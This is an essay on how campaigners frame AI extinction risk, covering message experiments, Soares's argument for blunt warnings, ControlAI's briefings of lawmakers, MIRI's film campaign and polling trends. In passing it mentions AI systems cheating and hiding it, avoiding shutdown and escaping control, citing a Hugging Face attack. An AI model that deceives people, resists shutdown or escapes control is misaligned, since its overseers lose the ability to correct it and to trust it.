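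2. **Record what people already believe without mentioning AI.** The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* explains how to count the answers: "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't.
3. **Let a computer choose the order at random.** Everyone gets the same two passages on separate pages and may skip the rest of the reading at any time, with full pay. The number who skip after the first page is a direct measure of how many stop listening.
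4. **Ask everyone the same questions, including those who skipped.** The main one, chosen in advance, should be how likely they think it is that superintelligence would kill everyone, with the same type of answer box for all. Others can ask whether they felt pushed and what the writer is most afraid of. A link to a free workshop would show who wants to hear more.
5. **Repeat the question about three events a week later.** This shows whether the idea stayed with people once nobody was prompting them.

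Both groups read the same words, so any wish to please the researcher should affect them about equally. Two groups are enough to answer the question about order, but the trial would need a third to find out whether leaving extinction out altogether works even better. The analysis must also include the people who skipped.

At the rate Wilson paid, a six-minute study with 800 people would cost about $2,500. A two-minute follow-up with the roughly 600 who might return would bring the total to a little over $3,000. For comparison, Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for its message experiments. The 800-person trial could detect a rise from 10% to 17% in the share of people who stop reading.

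People paid to read alone still aren't much like people in a room with an organiser. A group that already runs workshops could toss a coin before each one to decide whether to cover superintelligence before or after present harms, and give everyone a short form at the start and the end. It should also count those who leave early. People in the same workshop hear the same questions and influence one another, so 1,000 attendees provide less information than 1,000 strangers would. But if their answers are only slightly more alike than strangers' (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), 50 workshops of 20 people could detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. The AI Safety Awareness Project had run that many workshops in libraries by January 2026.

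## Reports from campaigners who lead with extinction

Some campaigners think it is a mistake to look for a gentler opening. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urges people who fear extinction to say so "loudly and often", perhaps especially if they work in AI policy. Mild openings raise a question of honesty, but Soares also claims that they work worse than plain ones.

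### Soares's case for courage

Soares argues that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat it as a serious and widely shared concern if the speaker does. Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field have said that the danger is real, so speakers don't need to present it as a fringe worry.

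Soares also thinks that softened claims sound evasive. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the people drafting it to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. They didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described AI regulation as helping China or entrenching big technology companies, and he concluded that the real message had never reached them. The request for annual reports seemed "fishy" because someone who expected everybody to die would hardly ask for so little. Advocates who fear superintelligence but discuss only bioweapons have a similar problem, because next year they may have to admit that they had something much worse in mind.

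Soares suspects that many advocates soften their message because they feel awkward saying something so far from the consensus and mistake that discomfort for the audience's. When they do say it, they signal that they find the idea weird, so the audience's reaction isn't a fair test of the message. He describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official reported having much bigger worries and said that superintelligence might start wiping people out in as little as three years.

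If Soares is right, the volunteer who replied to the Rochester post may have provoked defensiveness by seeming uneasy rather than by mentioning superintelligence. The written experiments are consistent with this idea, since readers can't see a writer's unease and Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines didn't backfire. But they are equally consistent with the simpler view that most people never react defensively. Telling the two explanations apart would require delivering the same words confidently to one audience and sheepishly to another.

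Soares judges courage by what people say, not how forcefully they say it. He is happy for an advocate to tell a senator politely that they needn't agree and can still work together on other things. An advocate meets his standard by naming the main problem, as in "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." An appeal to a tiny chance of a terrible outcome fails if the speaker believes the chance is substantial. Neel Nanda's pitch would probably fail too, because he deliberately understated his own estimate.

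### Objections from his readers

A commenter called Buck agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may feel unable to ask for reasons. Buck tries to show which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which need more argument, such as that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to condescend or pretend. He wanted advocates to be confident about the simpler point that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90%.

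One commenter who leaned towards 25% still couldn't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping AI could make things much worse. The commenter compared this to leftists in Iran who argued confidently that the Shah's regime should end, when a great deal depended on how it ended. Some advocates hold complicated views like this, so they can't always give a blunt message honestly.

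Another reader noticed that the statements Soares approved of mostly began with "I", while those he disliked told listeners what "we can all agree" on or what was worth their attention. His preferred statements might instead work because they leave listeners free to disagree, which Brehm's theory of reactance predicts would lower resistance. An organiser could get the same benefit with a mild claim, such as "I worry about how many mistakes these systems make".

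A commenter also objected that the dinner story shows at most which beliefs an official will receive well, not how anyone should express them. This official already held the alarming belief, so nobody had to argue for it. Soares replied that the other guests spoke more frankly at later meetings he attended, and that this seemed to him to work well.

Commenters also doubted that a tougher SB 1047 would have done better, since opponents could have attacked it more easily. Soares recalled thinking at the time that a blunter bill was less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. A friend who helped draft the bill thought it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concedes in the post that they both took the bill's defeat as support for what they already believed, so it couldn't settle their disagreement.

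The most damaging objection to relying on such stories is that politicians have become more receptive almost entirely because AI has improved, and blunt advocates happened to be speaking when people became ready to listen. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before the Chinese company DeepSeek's models changed the conversation in Washington. He gave some of the credit to people who had spent years speaking bluntly, but he also thought that examples of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown, had persuaded people at least as much as new capabilities had. Engagious found something similar when it added the Hugging Face break-in to its script, and an organiser can use such examples without opening with extinction.

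### ControlAI's briefings

The campaign group ControlAI is a better-documented case. In September 2024 it began asking British lawmakers to support a statement whose first sentence says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies think reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

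Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with British parliamentarians, showed early versions to staffers and MPs, who told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. The campaign has grown considerably since then.

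| Date | Briefings | Supporters in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 70 UK parliamentarians | About one in three of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings in the UK | More than 100 |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers across several countries, plus more than 90 US congressional offices | More than 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings in the UK | 125 |
| Latest count, undated | More than 400 lawmakers in the US, UK, Canada and Germany | More than 125 |

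The February figures come from García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and the March figures from *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza, gives the May 2026 figures. The latest figures are on ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, which also lists more than 30 supporters in Canada.

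Those staffers and MPs were wrong that nobody would sign. A signature is also better evidence than a compliment, because parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. But the 125 supporters are only about 9% of the members of the UK's national and devolved legislatures, and a supporter can agree that the statement's first sentence accurately reports what experts have said without expecting extinction.

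Not all of the supporters signed because of a briefing. lgonza puts the success rate of meetings at about 48.5% among politicians who didn't already support the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so more than 40 supporters seem to have signed without first hearing the argument in person. Emails from constituents account for perhaps five to ten of these. García Martínez says that once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began introducing colleagues, who found it easier to get involved when they saw people they trusted doing so. In Hollander's terms, the first supporters lent the campaign their own credit.

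She describes the message as spreading faster and faster, and it did begin to reach debates and newspapers. But growth in signatures slowed. The count rose from roughly 25 in May 2025 to 100 around December, then took about five months to gain the next 25. The most receptive lawmakers may have already signed, or the group may have moved on to asking for more.

By September 2026, ControlAI was asking for a ban on superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to impose one, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then signed a letter urging Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government rejected it as the wrong approach. Bills of this kind very rarely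 become law anyway, but dozens of politicians still endorsed a ban, which is a much more controversial request than "binding regulation".

### What the briefers say about wording

García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, despite ControlAI's success in leading with extinction. The listener asks "How so?", and a campaigner with no scientific standing has to prove it on the spot. She begins with the experts' warning and hands over the list of people who signed it. The lawmaker reads the names, sometimes remarking on Bill Gates, and by the end the claim comes from people the lawmaker recognizes. She then says that she too was surprised to see the people building AI on the list, and asks what was worrying them.

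This lets her mention extinction within minutes and still build up to the explanation. She avoids terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems", and explains how AI works before saying that it might scheme against its users. She uses the line "AI is grown, not built" to explain that engineers train a system on data rather than program its abilities line by line, and don't fully understand the result. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that their products are safe. The comparison is easy to follow, but listeners can get sidetracked into discussing bridges for the rest of the meeting.

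She relies on company heads, but warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei did not move conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. Some parliamentarians also suspect that chief executives are hyping their products. She answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some former employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to issue warnings. Engagious did not report testing this reply.

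A vague dismissal such as "That won't happen" often rests on a specific, unstated belief. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Asking whether boards always prevent harm works better than repeating the warning. Other people think a machine would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone, so it helps to correct this before they raise it. A staffer said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Someone who believes this will find it hard to take superintelligence seriously.

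García Martínez later described a briefing in which a parliamentarian interrupted halfway through to ask what they could do, since it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now brings up practical steps much earlier, as Witte's model recommends. Lawmakers are an unusually good audience for this approach because they can ask ministers questions, call debates and propose amendments, while a student who hears the same warning has far fewer options.

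She gives every party the same message and distrusts advocates who merely sound sure of themselves. In her view, people earn trust by knowing the details, saying how certain they are and admitting when a question is outside their field. This is closer to Buck's position than to a simple reading of Soares's. She keeps about 80% of the pitch fixed and tries out new examples in the rest.

### No milder campaign to compare

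lgonza compared the signature drive with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 MPs in a year, and Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year. The writers belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. They also chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns to compare it with, which makes the result more impressive.

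None of the eight campaigns was about AI, however, so the comparison tests personal briefings more than talk of extinction. To measure the effect of the word "extinction", ControlAI would have had to offer half of the lawmakers a statement without it. If 60% would have signed that milder version, the group's records would look the same as they do now, and its staff could not know that the word had lost them signatures. The milder version might also have done worse, because busy politicians saw no reason to make time for it.

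Lawmakers also chose whether to meet, so those who thought the subject absurd could ignore the email. Those who accepted had up to 45 minutes with someone who could answer their questions, an opportunity the Americans who ranked extinction last in the MaxDiff exercise did not have.

Events also helped the campaigners. García Martínez says that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt existing laws and to want to understand AI better. A present harm seems to have made it easier to discuss superintelligence with them, as supporters of mild openings would predict. In the United States, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members of a congressional subcommittee voiced fears about AI's destructive potential at a roundtable in April 2026. Politicians were clearly growing more anxious in more than one country, and a count of British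 signatures can't show how much of the increase came from briefings.

Other organisers are also less likely to hear about failures than successes. If twenty small groups tried the same approach and nineteen failed, few of the nineteen would write up their lessons, and the twentieth group's success might look like proof that the approach works. There is less reason to suspect this bias in ControlAI's one-in-three rate than in most such reports, including Soares's collection of anecdotes, because ControlAI published the rate in May 2025, before it could know how the campaign would turn out.

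### A Harvard audience and a bestseller

Soares also has survey data from the March 2026 Harvard event, where he was the speaker. He co-authored the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, although 54 of the 89 people who answered both times didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. About 180 people attended, so the 89 were about half of the audience.

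The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The audience had chosen to come, and before the talk 93% of the 89 people surveyed already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. So the event mostly shows that a blunt speaker can move people who are already worried.

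The result for newcomers, 60% of whom raised their estimate while none lowered it, is also uncertain. Because there were only 15 newcomers, the true share who would lower their estimate could be as high as 18%. Attendees also weren't asked until after the event how much they had known about the subject beforehand. Someone who had just heard a striking argument for the first time might decide that they had known very little before, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were. Asking everyone as they arrived would have avoided this problem.

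The book's reception is Soares's main evidence that the world is ready for blunt warnings. He reports that his emails to famous strangers got few replies, and that most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. But of the seven national security professionals he approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington would accept, but added that the fact that speaking courageously worked in 2025 didn't prove it would have worked in 2023.

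Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) call the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* an instant bestseller in a post of the same name marking its first anniversary. They list admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and mention that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. Support from both left and right counts against the idea that only certain people can stand to hear about extinction.

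Sales are harder to interpret. Before publication, Soares asked readers who already shared his concerns to order copies early to help the book onto bestseller lists, so some of its success reflects an organised group of supporters. Sales figures also don't show how many people found the title ridiculous. Still, people bought a book whose title put the most alarming claim first, so an extreme opening can at least get attention on a large scale.

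### An advert without the argument

In November 2026 MIRI began a campaign called "Do Not Accept" with the agency Don't Panic, built around a short film for cinemas. Its theme is that AI companies have signed everyone up to terms without their agreement. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. According to rcc, neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence, and some viewers may confuse the term with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI.

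rcc had no objection to emotion. The complaint was that the film makes viewers feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without explaining how one leads to the other. One reply called the film fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill people. Both views depend on what the audience knows. For someone who has read about the Hugging Face attack, a short film can work as a reminder, but someone who hasn't may need the missing step.

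*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that first appeared on MIRI's website, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The film could give this definition in a few seconds. Without it, many viewers will probably picture the dangerous machines they have seen in Hollywood movies.

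MIRI is about as committed to plain talk of extinction as any organisation, but its campaign website, *Do not accept*, differs from the film by beginning with something that has already happened. The first item on its list of things people have "accepted" is that AI systems are already escaping control, illustrated by the attack on Hugging Face. The site then says that nobody understands how the systems work and that companies keep breaking their safety promises.

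### Whether the public should come first

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues against the blunt strategy, saying that sounding the alarm before building broad public support has its own dangers. A frightened lawmaker without the support of voters may do very little. Some of Soares's own evidence fits this. Several members of Congress praised his book in private, but when he wrote his essay, none of them was willing to endorse it in public.

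Past campaigns also give this view some support. lgonza points out that the most successful ones had grassroots support as well as allies in Parliament. Before Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, Friends of the Earth had mobilised around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI has a mailing list of about the same size, but only a quarter of its subscribers are in Britain, and they had sent just over 10,000 emails. Raising the alarm early can also prompt opponents to act before supporters have organised. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were mobilising up to $200 million against American politicians they considered unfriendly to AI development.

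Campaigners who lead with extinction can answer that people won't organise against a danger nobody has told them about. ControlAI set out to make the problem widely known before expecting governments to solve it. One of its supporters, the former defence secretary Des Browne, has since called for a prohibition in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He argues that uncontrollable AI "could extinguish humanity" and that no state has an interest in building it (Browne, 2026). When a respected politician says this in public, it becomes easier for voters to say it too, so work with lawmakers may help build the public that Transformer wants.

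The two sides disagree most about what happens to people who join for milder reasons. Soares fears that talking to lawmakers only about bioweapons teaches them that superintelligence isn't a respectable subject, and may stop them thinking about it just as they were beginning to. Transformer predicts that concern about jobs and surveillance will lead people to worry about existential risk. If the members of a broad movement never came to share that worry, the movement might still win good laws on jobs and surveillance, but its leaders would have to make the blunt case about extinction to their own supporters before asking them to back a ban on superintelligence.

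## What polls show about how strange AI risk now sounds

Hurford argued in 2014 that promoting strange ideas has drawbacks, partly because people take their cue from others, few of whom believe those ideas. Belief that AI could cause human extinction is no longer so rare. In a September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Polls can't show how people react when an organiser raises the subject, but they show how many already partly believe in the risk, and that number was large well before 2026.

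### One question since 2023

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The Rochester club probably put up its poster around then, so many people who walked past it may already have shared the worry that its author left out.

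Critics objected that the survey had primed people. Before the question about extinction, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then about a proposed pause in AI development, in a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Days later, YouGov repeated the poll with 1,000 people. It dropped the first question, moved the second after the one about extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46%.

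The second poll also asked about eight other ways humanity might end. AI ranked fifth of the nine, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were concerned about an alien invasion, so the results evidently include some very mild worries. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. These answers are inconsistent, seemingly because naming a danger makes people more likely to say it concerns them.

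"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because so much is at stake, while someone who puts it at 20% may never think about it.

These weaknesses matter less when YouGov asks nearly the same question again. The table adds later results from YouGov (2023, 2025 and 2026) and one from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
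|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Concern fell by about ten points and then recovered. It was still 37% in March 2025, and the later rise to 45% is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. So in the spring of 2026, Americans were about as worried as they had been three years earlier.

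In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Familiarity therefore doesn't simply make people calmer, although people may have relaxed in 2024 because they had got used to chatbots.

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024, when concern was probably falling. Their extinction headlines didn't backfire on average, even though the audience was, if anything, less worried than the one an organiser would meet now.

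### The week of Coxon's resignation

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

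On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and soon called such fears a hoax.

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. The margin of error was 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so presumably didn't know.

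The majority depends on the people who answered "moderate", since only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers. "Moderate" might mean a 5% risk to one person and a 40% risk to another.

SmarterArticles concludes that the week's events "did move the numbers". Its earlier figure comes from an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But someone who puts the chance at 15% could call the risk moderate and the outcome unlikely, so the two polls can't show that belief rose by ten points.

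Britons had become more worried about AI after earlier warnings. In 2023, when senior AI scientists publicly warned of extinction, YouGov (2023) found that the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival had risen ten points, although ChatGPT had also become famous over that period. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry again in the week of the 2026 warnings.

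One American pollster asked the same question before and after that September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The warnings don't seem to have turned the public against AI in general, though people may have changed their minds about extinction, since the question was only about daily life.

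### Why the majorities differ so much

Six polls have produced quite different figures. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported the first, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes one by the magazine The Argument, and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes one by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette.

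| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Reported August 2023, registered voters | Could AI someday threaten the existence of the human race? | Yes: 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Yahoo News | October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
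| Politico | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How big is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026, adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |

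YouGov found little change when it repeated the same question, with 43% concerned in June 2025 and 45% in April 2026. Reading the results above as a trend would instead suggest that fear of extinction halved between October 2025 and June 2026, then more than doubled by September.

Small differences in wording explain some of the gaps between poll results. In 2023, about three quarters of voters accepted a claim worded as "could someday threaten", which is very easy to agree with, while fewer than half of adults said they were concerned. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is similarly mild.

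Another cause is the difference in how many people gave no opinion. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 18% chose "not sure", while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in the YouGov poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's. The remaining 20-point gap could come from the wording, the events of September or both. Grace and Young found that even the choice between a slider and buttons changed people's estimates of the risk.

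The wording of a poll question doesn't always change the results much. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the technology leaders' warning, and 60% with the warning and a reply from critics. With about 330 people per version, though, the test could have missed a difference of several points.

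### Who has changed their mind

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap from 18–21 September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

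Conservatives may have followed Trump, but the comparison covers three years, so it can't show how much of the gap opened in September. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters, and the two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain". The gap therefore doesn't mean that most conservatives find the idea absurd.

Organisers have described the difficulty of persuading people who associate AI risk with science fiction. Those people may come round after hearing about a real incident, as the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups did with the Hugging Face attack. A partisan divide creates a different difficulty, because people who associate the claim with the other party may distrust the example as well. The Engagious groups met before Trump called such fears a hoax, so their reactions may be a poor guide to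 how partisan listeners would respond.

Age also matters, and it favours student clubs. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. SmarterArticles reports that 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group. Pew's question covers every kind of worry about AI, including jobs. TechSpot's *Pew survey* notes that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier.

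### Machines smarter than people

The volunteer who replied to the Rochester post avoided talking about superintelligence because listeners got stuck on whether AI would be smarter than they were. Many people now accept that it could be. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 10% thought AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it was very or somewhat likely to become so. 27% thought this unlikely, and 19% weren't sure.

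Bryson Gillette included the strange idea in its poll question. Mousicos reports that the firm defined superintelligent AI as AI that would outdo people at almost any task, including strategy and persuasion. While 58% opposed building it, 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. That belief is close to the third step of the volunteer's pitch, that nobody knows how to make such a machine respect human values, and these voters agreed without hearing the first two steps. However, the question about control asked people to assume that somebody had built the machine, which is the part many of them doubt.

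People may also agree that AI poses risks without knowing much about it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Yet just under half could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately assess its ability to avoid being shut down. An organiser might therefore still need to explain the risks to people who readily agree that they exist.

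When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Organisers of the London debate and the AI Impacts polls had also found arguments about misuse persuasive. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting by themselves to harm people.

The policies campaigners ask for don't sound very strange now. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. It also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Most of the audience probably supports strict testing, even when an organiser hides the proposal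 because it sounds extreme.

### Agreeing without making it a priority

Salience, or how high an issue ranks among the problems people think about unprompted, is much lower than agreement. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI as less important than unemployment, war, mental health, climate change and other problems. They also found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through three years of prominent warnings.

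In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, did not name AI.

Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. The same poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the danger feels real, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

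Another explanation is that voters choose issues they think their vote can affect. Someone may believe that AI could kill everyone and still name health care, because candidates disagree about health care and the winner can change it. In Witte's terms, that person would perceive high threat but low efficacy. Some people may also have ranked AI third, which a question about the top two issues would miss.

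SmarterArticles gives two more pieces of evidence for indifference, and both are weak. The first is that AI was not among the 16 worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey, where 61% worried a great deal about health care. But a list that omits AI can't show where people would have ranked it. The second is a contrast between September's fears and a London march that drew about 300 people, but the march took place in February. The Argument's poll also came before September, so none of these figures shows whether the warnings made AI a higher priority.

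The low salience of AI risk suggests that listeners will agree and change the subject rather than start the argument organisers dread. A mild opening designed to win agreement does little for people who already agree. They may need to hear what a particular law would change, or what a student could usefully do.

A student club may find enough members among the few people who are already worried about AI. About 2% of voters in The Argument's poll both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. If students at a university of 10,000 resembled those voters, 200 of them would hold both views, and the club would only need to tell them about its meetings.

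### Sincere but not trusted

People may accept a strange message and still reject the messenger. Serazio and others suspect that the AI industry's warnings work as advertising, and the Politico poll gives a rough idea of how many people agree. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Serazio thinks a warning can be both sincere and promotional, so he could have chosen either answer.

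However, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. These results are compatible, because someone who keeps building something he believes could kill everyone can be sincere about the danger and still be a poor choice to guard against it. An organiser can therefore quote Altman or Amodei to show that insiders are worried, but shouldn't expect an audience to defer to them, since the conservatives in the first Engagious groups didn't.

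These questions were about famous executives, who are a different kind of messenger from effective altruism. Newcomers who dislike the movement might reject a warning that would have seemed reasonable from someone else, but if they have never heard of it, any resistance must come from the message or the speaker's manner. A university with both an EA club and an AI safety club could separate the effect of the movement's reputation from that of the message by printing the same event poster under each club's name and comparing how many people came.

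### From a poll to a conversation

Even a claim that most people accept will provoke plenty of arguments. If an organiser talked about extinction with 50 people who resembled the Politico sample, about 11 would think the risk very small or nonexistent, and those 11 could account for all of the organiser's stories about hostile newcomers.

People answering an online poll also face no social pressure from a speaker, who might ask for their reasons or invite them to a six-week reading group. They can't ask for an explanation either, whereas the lawmakers asked "How so?" when García Martínez told them about extinction. Some people who tick "somewhat concerned" would be annoyed if a stranger at a student fair raised the same concern, and some who tick "not at all concerned" might be curious to hear why anyone disagrees.

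People who give the same answer can also have very different reactions. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes Molly Kinder, who stopped suddenly in the street while scrolling through the insiders' warnings on her way home from taking her children to school. A pollster would probably have recorded her as "very concerned", along with people who ticked the box and moved straight on to the next question.

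An organiser could learn more by handing out YouGov's question on a card at the start of an event and noting how each person responded when the talk reached superintelligence. Objections mostly from people who had ticked "not at all concerned" would be ordinary disagreement, but if they came mostly from people who had said they were worried, the problem would more likely be how the speaker was talking to them.
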